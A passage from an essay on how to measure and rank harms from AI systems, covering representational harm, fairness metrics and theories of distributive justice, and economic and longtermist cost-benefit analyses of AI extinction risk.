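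Chien and Danks found that nearly all existing definitions of representational harm refer to observable behaviour, such as discrimination or violence. They want to measure changes in what people think and feel, which they consider the harm itself, with later behaviour only a symptom. Suppose a lender's software wrongly labels a woman a credit risk but approves her loan anyway. She has lost no money, but she may think less of herself. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these changes, including social anxiety and regret over decisions. But few users would answer a questionnaire after every conversation, and those who did might not be typical, so Chien and Danks expect researchers will often have to infer the harm from behaviour. A questionnaire also can't show what caused someone's anxiety unless researchers compare people who saw the output with people who didn't.

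Existing benchmarks may not measure bias in a model's outputs. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how different tests rank the same models. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias test, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, so a model may improve its BBQ accuracy mainly by reasoning better. The comparison left out BBQ's separate bias score. Results also vary by language. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), the stereotype scores of ten models ranged from 0.521 to 0.552 in English but only from 0.510 to 0.521 in other languages, so the test barely separated the models outside English.

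Training can also suppress a model's offensive word associations while leaving its decisions biased. To check for this, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) adds a decision task. The model reads about two invented writers, one of whom uses dialect, and has to choose, for example, which should apply to be a farmworker and which a psychiatrist.

### The measures researchers have, and the ones practitioners use

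In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, the last gathered in February 2024. They sorted the measures by the five types of harm.

| Type of harm | Measures | Share | What they typically capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% | Privacy leaks; how far users follow a system's advice |
| Social-system | 205 | 25.9% | Whether users can understand a system; its energy use |
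| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% | Differences between groups in approvals or errors |
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% | Stereotyped associations; how often groups appear in data or results |
| Quality of service | 53 | 6.7% | Differences between groups in accuracy |

The gap between 198 and 104 partly reflects wording, because some allocative and representational measures use similar calculations and Rismani and colleagues classified them by how the original paper described them. More seriously, none of the representational measures covered people using a system. In the whole collection, the reviewers found no one who had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users later experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

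For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) held one-hour interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models, between June and August 2024. Six worked at large technology companies, and the others at AI start-ups, large companies in other industries and a nonprofit. All 12 had rejected public tests because the tests did not fit their systems, and no more than two of them used the same test. One practitioner had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias and found that many of its texts merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable with public benchmarks because models may have trained on the answers. Several gave low priority to measuring harms that they didn't know how to fix.

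These interviews can't show how common the problems are. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 strangers and interviewed one of them, and they suspect that practitioners who had struggled with public tests were more willing to talk.

### Equal standing

Kong argues that most fairness researchers misunderstand what is wrong with representational harm because they assume that unfair systems are wrong for distributing goods, usually opportunities, unequally. That explains what was wrong with the refused mortgages, but not with the "gorillas" label, which didn't reduce anyone's share of anything. Kong draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that the aim of equality is a society in which people relate to one another as equals. A social hierarchy can prevent this by stigmatising a group, by giving its interests less weight in the way institutions work, or by subjecting it to other people's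 arbitrary power.

If Kong is right, no reallocation of goods can repair the harm. Google could have paid $1,000 to everyone its software mislabelled, but the app would still have classed them as animals. Kong still includes distribution in the account, because a group whose interests count for less usually ends up with fewer goods too.

A defender of the distributive view could reply that respect is also a good, and that societies distribute it unequally. But nobody can transfer respect from one group to another as they can money. To give a group its fair share, people have to stop treating the group as inferior, which is what Kong asks for. The dispute therefore matters most when a company offers compensation instead of changing its system.

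An economist might object that a stereotype matters only through its later effects, such as lost jobs or anxiety. This is a sensible way to set priorities, since a mistranslation that deters girls from medicine deserves attention before one that nobody notices. *Fairness in representation* (2019) partly supports the objection. It formalises two kinds of stereotyping and shows how they produce allocative harms later in the machine-learning process, though it tested its remedies only on synthetic data. But if only later effects count, the findings of Rismani and colleagues imply that nobody knows how bad most representational harms are.

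The objection is right about some cases. Suppose a model writes a demeaning sentence during a test and deletes it before anyone reads it. This seems to be a harm under Corvi and colleagues' definition, but it is hard to say who was harmed. Suppose instead that a photo app labels a man as a gorilla, he shrugs it off, and nobody's behaviour changes. The company has still wronged him, much as the stranger who naps in your bed wrongs you. Chien and Danks could count any hurt he felt, but if he felt none, only an account based on standing explains what the company did wrong.

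### Harms that leave no gap

Kong's account applies to lasting hierarchies between social groups, so it leaves out some people whom a system treats badly. In one of Kong's examples, an insurer's model wrongly predicts that drivers of red cars will have more expensive accidents. Kong regards this as mainly an economic problem because it doesn't stem from a social hierarchy, but a driver overcharged $300 a year might still feel wronged. Group averages can also hide harm to individuals. Chien and Danks point out that a system may strongly discourage one person from applying for a job without much effect on the group.

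A hiring filter that rejects 40% of the qualified applicants in every group shows no gap between groups, and neither do the face database and the extinction risk in the invented list. Fairness researchers seldom look for such harms in other ways. Of the 367 fairness measures in Rismani and colleagues' collection, 351 concern allocation, representation or quality of service. A privacy measure might detect the face database, but to judge whether the database is worse than the biased hiring filter, a fairness researcher would also need to know how badly off each one leaves the people it affects.

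## Which rule of distribution should rank AI harms?

Political philosophers have three main rules for comparing harms to people who are not equally well off. On the equality view, a harm is worse if it widens the differences between people. On the priority view, the worse off a person is, the more their loss matters. On the sufficiency view, a harm matters most when it leaves someone without enough. All three usually favour protecting the poor before the rich, but they can rank the same harms differently.

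In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit uses a case from Thomas Nagel to separate equality from priority. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. They can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city where the disabled child could get special treatment but would gain less than the healthy child would in the suburb. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, and calls this an egalitarian decision. Parfit doubts that equality is the reason, because helping the disabled child would presumably be just as urgent if there were no healthy sibling.

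### Three formulas

Egalitarians in Parfit's sense believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. If *w* stands for a person's well-being, the simplest measure of this is the gap between the best and the worst off,

*G* = max(*w*) − min(*w*).

An index such as the Gini coefficient, which compares every pair of people, would also do.

The priority view adds up everyone's well-being after passing it through a curve *f* that rises more and more slowly:

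*V* = Σ *f*(*w*).

If *f* is the square root, a point of well-being counts about two and a half times as much for someone at 16 as for someone at 100. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a loss to a badly off person matters more because of that person's own level, regardless of how well off others are.

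The units here are well-being, not money. Economists hold that $100 usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, which is a factual claim about money. Prioritarians add the moral claim that even an equal gain in well-being matters more when it goes to the poor person.

The sufficiency view comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). According to *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* (2016), Frankfurt holds that what matters morally is whether somebody has enough, meaning enough for reasonable contentment, and not how much they have compared with others. The simplest formula counts the people below a threshold *t*:

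*N* = number of people with *w* < *t*.

### Three people and three harms

Three people have well-being of 100, 64 and 16, and a company can prevent only one of three harms from its AI system. The table uses the square root of well-being for the priority view and a threshold of 50 for the sufficiency view.

| Harm | Change | Loss in the plain sum | Loss in square roots | Change in number below 50 | Change in gap |
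|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 → 81 | 19 | 1 | 0 | −19 |
| Y | 64 → 49 | 15 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Z | 16 → 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 | +12 |

Someone who simply adds up well-being would prevent X. A prioritarian would prevent Z and be indifferent between X and Y. Someone who counts people below the threshold would prevent Y and wouldn't count X or Z as harms. An egalitarian would prevent Z but would regard X as an improvement, because it narrows the gap from 84 to 65.

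Egalitarians may also disagree with each other about Y. Y leaves the gap between top and bottom at 84 but raises the Gini coefficient from 0.31 to 0.34, because the differences between people make up a larger share of a smaller total.

### The levelling-down objection

A pure egalitarian would welcome Harm X, although it takes 19 points from the best-off person and gives nothing to anyone. Parfit calls this problem the Levelling Down Objection. In his harsher example, if natural inequalities are bad, it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even though this would do nothing for the blind.

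Most egalitarians reply that they care about well-being as well as equality, so they can judge X worse overall because the loss of 19 points outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit agrees that this is a serious position. A moderate egalitarian can prefer a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100, but prefer everyone at 100 to a world with half at 70 and half at 200, even though the better off would gain more than three times what the others would lose. The objection, however, is that egalitarians see something good in X, even if they would not recommend it. Parfit (2012) later insists on this point. A moral theory can rank outcomes correctly overall and still make implausible claims about which facts make them better.

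The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the implication. He believes a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he would not blind anybody. He also rejects the idea that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. It seems bad, for example, if murderers fare better than saints, even if this is bad for no one. Parfit concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

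Another reply suits AI better, because companies and governments choose what their systems do. "Deontic" egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, object to inequality only when somebody wrongly produces it. If a bank's software gives women lower credit limits than equally reliable men, these egalitarians can say that the women have a claim to the same limits as the men, but not to have the men's limits cut to match theirs. This reply avoids levelling down, but it brings the distributive conception much closer to the rights-based one, and it helps little in ranking harms that nobody wrongly caused.

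### How much is enough?

The headcount leaves out Z because the person at 16 was already below the threshold and could lose everything without changing the count. With a threshold of 15 it would include only Z, and with a threshold of 90 only X, so whoever sets the threshold decides the ranking. An agency trying to improve its figures would also do best to help people at 49 rather than those at 16.

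Sufficientarians can avoid this by adding up how far people fall short of the threshold, instead of counting the people below it. With a threshold of 50, Z then counts as 12, Y as 1 and X as 0, which is a more sensible order. But losses that leave people above the threshold still don't count, even a fall from 100 to 51.

A committed sufficientarian might accept that, since someone with enough has no urgent complaint. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, uses this point against the priority view, which can favour small benefits to people who are already well off over substantial benefits to people who are even better off. If a chatbot company overcharges a millionaire and a billionaire by the same amount, the millionaire's refund hardly seems more urgent. Prioritarians can answer that they may give almost equal weight to benefits for people this well off, so the difference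 hardly matters.

Frankfurt's own threshold varies with each person's aims and circumstances. This avoids imposing one arbitrary line on everybody, but a company can't find out what would make each of its users content, and someone who has grown used to rejection may be content with very little. The sufficiency view seems most useful where there is already some independent basis for a threshold, such as the cost of food and housing. Even there, it can't replace concern for people far below the line.

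### How steep is the curve?

The priority view has a similar problem, because its ranking depends on the curve. If *f* is *w* to the power of 0.9, which is nearly a straight line, X is the worst harm (10.9), followed by Y (9.0) and Z (8.6), the same order as in the plain sum. Z overtakes X once the power falls below about 0.8. The logarithm, which is steeper than the square root at low values of *w*, puts Z far ahead and breaks the tie between X and Y by ranking Y as worse.

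Parfit's "Divided World" shows how much can depend on the amount of extra weight given to the worse off. Half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. Parfit suggests that a prioritarian could prefer a world with everyone at 140. The square root still ranks the divided world higher (an average of 12.07, against 11.83 in the equal world), and so does the logarithm. A curve that gives even more weight to the worse off, such as −1/*w*, ranks the equal world higher.

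Parfit admits that the priority view does not specify how much priority the worse off should get, and that people must use their judgement. Egalitarians who also value well-being likewise have no formula for deciding whether everyone at 150 is better than half at 130 and half at 200. An assessor can try several curves and report which conclusions hold across them, much as economists can with the income weights they apply to displaced workers. In the three-person example, Z comes first on every power curve with an exponent below 0.8 and on the logarithm, so the case for preventing it is fairly robust. This assumes that it makes sense to add losses across people, which some philosophers deny.

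### Fairness metrics as rules of distribution

Fairness metrics for AI also contain a rule of distribution, though their users don't always notice it. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break a metric into four choices: what a decision is worth to the people it affects, which groups to compare, which features give people different claims, and what pattern the result should follow. If *U*₀ and *U*₁ are the average expected benefits to two groups, the main patterns are:

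- equality: make |*U*₀ − *U*₁| zero;
- priority: maximise *k* × *U*(worse-off group) + *U*(better-off group), with *k* greater than 1;
- sufficiency: bring both groups up to at least *t*;
- maximin: make the worse-off group as well off as possible, which amounts to an infinite *k*.

Baumann and colleagues show that the standard metrics all use the equality pattern. Statistical parity, for example, requires a bank to approve the same share of men and women. "Equality of opportunity" requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. This assumes that nobody else has a claim to a loan and that a loan is worth the same to every applicant who would repay. The other patterns are rare in computing research. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers and sorts their ethical principles into twelve types, which include egalitarianism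 and maximin but not priority or sufficiency.

These formulas compare groups, whereas theories of distributive justice usually concern individuals, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out. If women are on average worse off than men, the group version of the priority view gives extra weight to a rich woman and none to a poor man. Parfit's version, which applies to individuals, would give the extra weight to the poor man instead.

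Baumann and colleagues use an invented medical case to show how parity can hurt the group it is meant to help. A new drug cures cancer but can cause severe side effects, which are more likely in minority patients. On a scale where −1 is the loss of a year in full health, an untreated patient is at −0.4, a patient cured without side effects at 0, and a patient with side effects at −0.8. Treatment is therefore worth having only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. The hospital uses this threshold, so it treats fewer minority patients.

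To reach statistical parity, the hospital has to treat minority patients who have worse odds of avoiding side effects. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding them goes from −0.4 untreated to an expected −0.56 treated. The hospital may also turn away majority patients who would have benefited, such as one with a 60% chance, who goes from an expected −0.32 treated to −0.4 untreated. Both groups are then likely to be worse off. A maximin rule would not require either change. Baumann and colleagues also suggest keeping the equality pattern but adding a floor for each group, set at the level it would have without any fairness requirement.

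### Levelling down in fair machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often level down in practice because they measure fairness only as a gap between groups. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default". Their main example is a hypothetical system for predicting lung cancer that has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, meaning that it flags a smaller share of the Black patients who will develop cancer as high-risk.

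Suppose recall is 90% for white patients and 70% for Black patients. The developer can reclassify some Black patients as high-risk when the system is unsure about them, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. This might raise recall for Black patients to 80%, beyond which the false alarms become unacceptable. The developer can still close the rest of the gap by reclassifying white patients as low-risk until their recall is also 80%. The system would then miss another 100 cancers for every 1,000 white patients who will develop the disease, and no Black patient would be better off.

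This can happen without anyone intending it. A parity metric requires equal rates but does not specify what the rate should be, so developers choose the most accurate model that meets it. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy means changing the least certain predictions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Bringing the worse-off group all the way up would mean overriding more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

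To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, with slightly more complex models, under three metrics. Each time, the software raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360, another widely used toolkit, did the same on German credit data. One group gained in every test, so these results don't show harm without benefit. Stronger evidence comes from a 2022 study by Zietlow and colleagues, which Mittelstadt and colleagues cite. It found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced average recall for every group, a loss that a developer who reports only the gap between groups would not notice.

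Whether the advantaged group's loss is pointless depends on what the system allocates. A hospital can often flag more Black patients without flagging fewer white ones. But an employer with 100 jobs to fill can't hire more women without hiring fewer men, so the men's lower rate is necessary for the women's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing to produce the gain, so their complaint applies well to diagnosis but much less to hiring.

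Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, such as a level of recall that the system must reach for every group, and would keep gap measures as a warning sign. This is a sufficiency rule, and someone must still choose the minimum. They concede that there is no objective point at which further gains in recall stop being worth the lost accuracy. A regulator might also level down on purpose, by banning the cancer system until it works equally well for everyone, hoping that the developer will improve it. That could be justified, but only by the later benefit to Black patients, which a prioritarian can count too.

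### When everyone loses

Suppose an AI system kills all three people in the example, and death counts as a well-being of zero. The gap falls from 84 to 0, which is perfect equality. The sum of square roots falls from 22 to 0, its largest possible loss. The number of people below 50 rises from one to three, so the headcount also gets worse, but it can stay the same after a smaller harm. If everyone loses 12 points instead, the second person is left at 52, and neither the headcount nor the gap changes. The sum of square roots falls by 3.4, of which 2 comes from the worst-off person.

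These losses count under the priority view because it is based on each person's own level of well-being, so a harm can be serious even if it leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. An egalitarian needs a second principle to condemn such a harm, whereas Parfit thinks people could hold the priority view as their only principle.

The priority view still has some uncomfortable results. On the square-root curve, the death of the person at 100 counts as 10 and the death of the person at 16 as only 4, because the better-off person has more to lose. The plain sum is even more lopsided, at 100 to 16. With the logarithm, a fall to zero is an infinite loss, so the 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in the invented list would outweigh every other harm, as would even a one in a billion chance. Parfit also compares only outcomes that involve the same people, so his version of the view covers the deaths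 of people now alive but doesn't settle how much weight to give people who would never be born.

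## How do economists and longtermists add up AI harms?

Economists usually add up harms with cost-benefit analysis. They put a money value on every gain and loss, give less weight to those that come later, and compare the totals. A safety measure passes if its benefits exceed its costs, regardless of who gains or loses. Lost wages are already in dollars but deaths are not, so economists have to put a price on a small change in the risk of death.

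### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

Nobody in the group has agreed to die for $10 million. The figure only describes how they trade money against small risks.

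Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to measure what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can ask them, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they get for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

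Agencies also discount future benefits. The White House office that reviews regulations asks them to use annual rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved today.

### Jones's calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies these values to extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). This reflects the value of all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, so nobody would have to pay it in one year. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how well the spending works.

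Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. The comparison is loose, because the 0.3% is the share who died despite the precautions, not the share the precautions saved, and Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and his co-authors assumed a death rate of 0.44% and found that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

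Jones then builds a model in which a representative person divides income between consumption and safety. Spending *x* reduces the chance of extinction to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and α measures how quickly spending works. The person should keep paying until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones used these values:

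| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removed by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

In Jones's baseline case, people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

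These results are hard to reconcile with the $100,000, which is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. Spread over ten years, that is about 12% of GDP per head a year. Yet the baseline result is to spend 15.8% a year to remove a third of the risk, so each person would pay about $134,000 for safety worth about $33,000. The reason seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, whose formula compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's lost consumption.

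If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. The share of simulations that justify spending 1% of GDP would also fall well below half. Spending is still justified if the risk is higher. With Jones's other baseline values, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can still reach his conclusion, but someone who puts the risk at 1% can reach it only by assuming that safety spending works better than Jones assumes.

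### How much risk is growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), he considers whether to use a dangerous AI at all. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an online summary for non-economists, explains the simplest version. People run the AI for *T* years, during which the economy grows at rate *g* and the annual risk of extinction is *m*. They then switch it off. They want to maximise their chance of survival multiplied by the well-being *u* that they get from consumption *c*:

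*e*^(−*mT*) × *u*(*c*), with *c* growing at rate *g*.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that they should stop when

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ *m*.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar benefits them less. If the AI brings 30% growth at a 1% annual risk, people should run it until a year of life is worth 30 years of consumption.

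How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. At 2, well-being approaches a ceiling, which in Jones's calibration is only about a sixth above today's level. Suppose growth is 10% and the annual risk of extinction is 1%. With a coefficient of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have taken a 33% chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start with either coefficient.

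Longer lives can make much larger risks acceptable, because extra years don't lose their value in the way extra dollars do. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, but would live another 80 if AI cured enough diseases, could accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death and still expect as many years of life. This assumes that only the number of years matters, that later years count as much as earlier ones, and that people couldn't get the same cures a little later from a safer system.

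The online summary makes a similar point about growth. In the simple model, the economy stops growing without AI, and allowing for ordinary growth of 2% weakens the case for accepting high risks. The summary also covers a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises expected welfare by up to 3.27% or lowers it by around 0.4%.

### Thresholds for extinction risk

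Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world in which AI takes over economic decisions with one in which humans keep control. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. If the takeover goes well, growth rises to 30% a year, compared with 1.75% under human control. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is:

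| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer the middle row because most studies of individual behaviour find a coefficient above 1. On the same assumptions, they find that people should accept certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The two thresholds are related because, at a 3% discount rate, everything more than 196 years away counts for only 0.28% of the total. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, people would never accept the takeover.

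The 0.28% threshold depends on a less visible assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, people today then already have more than 99% of the well-being that any amount of wealth could bring, so further growth adds almost nothing. The assumption also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Putting Jones's figure into the same formula raises the threshold to about 16%. Greater risk aversion still makes people more cautious, but the very low thresholds depend heavily on this assumption.

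Growiec and Prettner also calculate, using a coefficient of 1, what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. In an economy growing at 30% a year, that would only set consumption back by seven years. The figure is little guide to what anyone should pay in an economy that grows at 2%.

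### The longtermist addition

All these calculations can leave out people who are not yet born. Longtermists add them, and Shulman and Thornley set out the best-known argument for doing so. The expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will on average be good, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. It follows that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. (Many people reject the third premise, and philosophers dispute whether people who never exist can lose anything.)

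Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves a million future lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 among the 8 billion people alive now. At $10 million each, the future lives would justify spending $10 trillion. Discounting could greatly reduce that figure, because at 3% a year a life 200 years from now counts for less than 1/300 of a life today. Longtermists tend to use much lower rates because they think a later death is just as bad.

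Even a little concern for the future can change the result. Jones adds one future generation, as large as the present one, and values each new life at twice the remaining life of an average American. In his baseline, this raises spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the cost counted over all ten years, it raises spending from zero to about 2.7%. In that case, at a risk of 1% and with Jones's assumptions about what money can do, spending is justified only if future people are counted.

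Not all longtermists accept this argument. Some care more about preventing future suffering than about making sure that future people exist.

### Can cost-benefit analysis do the same work?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future people don't count. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% risk per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

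They then propose a set of US measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that the measures reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

- a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation;
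- at $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, this is worth $1.27 trillion;
- discounted at 7% for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

The benefits exceed the costs even with these cautious values. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

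Most of the money in this package would be spent on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI, so the total doesn't show whether AI safety spending pays for itself. At the same values, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists should not ask governments for more than cost-benefit analysis supports. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice is worth making to reduce the risk even slightly. A government acting on this view might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies and to pay scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies. Voters would not keep such a government in office. They add that longtermists also have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

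They believe that little would be lost by stopping earlier, because the cheapest measures achieve most of the reduction in risk. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only a further quarter of a point. They would rely on voters' generosity to fund shelters that would help survivors rebuild, because these do little for most people alive today. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

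A committed longtermist could reply that the last bit of risk still matters enormously. With a trillion future lives at stake, reducing the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley's case is therefore stronger as advice about what governments can do than as a way to reconcile the two theories.

### Is extinction just a very large number of deaths?

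The studies behind the VSL usually concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, but Jones applies the result to a risk a hundred times as large. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. His model partly allows for this, because each further dollar of spending reduces well-being more as people become poorer. The harder problem is that the studies estimate what people would pay to avoid their own deaths while everyone else lives on. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones has to treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths. People may care about extinction less than that sum implies, or much more, as longtermists do.

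Chevalier compares Jones's figures with what the United States spends on defence against asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. She estimates that a programme costing about $3 billion halved the risk from asteroids, which lowered each American's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

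Her estimate is rough, and she describes the halving as a guess. If the risk stays lower for longer than ten years, the implied value of a life is even smaller. But low spending doesn't prove that people place a low value on survival. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small risks hard to judge, and that each country can leave the cost to others. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI. A country that slows its own AI development makes the sacrifice alone, while its rivals share the safety and may overtake it. Chevalier's figures are better evidence about what governments will do than about what they should do, and she agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly more.

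The probabilities are also guesses. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of doom from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), with a group of skilled forecasters at 0.38%. Even their strict threshold of 0.28% falls inside this range. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes in the wording of an earlier survey had an implausibly large effect on AI researchers' forecasts. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) describes a similar difficulty in attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Every potential expert witness had a personal stake, whether a career in physics or a fear of the black hole.

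Economists can reply that refusing to estimate a risk usually amounts to treating it as zero, which is also a guess. The exact probability may not matter for a cheap measure, such as the $10 billion for AI safety, but it matters a great deal for a plan that would cost 8% of GDP.

There is even less evidence on what safety spending achieves. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, their package buys about 20 times as much safety per dollar, though it covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. They defend their estimate by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This is plausible, since governments spend so little on these risks that some cheap and useful measures probably remain, but nobody has measured the effect. The difference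 between their conclusion and the corrected version of Jones's comes more from this assumption than from the value of a life.

### What vanishes in the sum

Jones's model has only one representative person, so it can't show who pays. A tax that raises 1% of GDP could fall mainly on investors in AI companies or on households that already struggle with food bills, and the total would be the same. Growiec and Prettner likewise leave inequality out of their calculations. Income weights could correct for this, but choosing them requires a view about distribution. The VSL also tends to be lower where people are poorer, because it depends on what they can afford.

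A 1% risk of death also counts the same in these calculations whether it comes from an asteroid or from a company that chose to build a dangerous system. Growiec and Prettner note that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that these people seem unusually willing to accept existential risk. On the rights-based conception, they could wrong everyone else by taking it without their consent, even if the expected benefits were large.

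Cost-benefit analysis can take some account of rights by asking what people would pay to see them respected. Shulman and Thornley support this, and they cite a US Justice Department analysis of rules on disabled people's access to buildings. The department noted that the rules would be worth their cost if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay pennies each on average. This supported the rules, but if the same people had been unwilling to pay anything, this part of the benefit would have been zero, even though a wheelchair user's claim to get into the building would have been just as strong.

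## Can many small harms outweigh a few grave ones?

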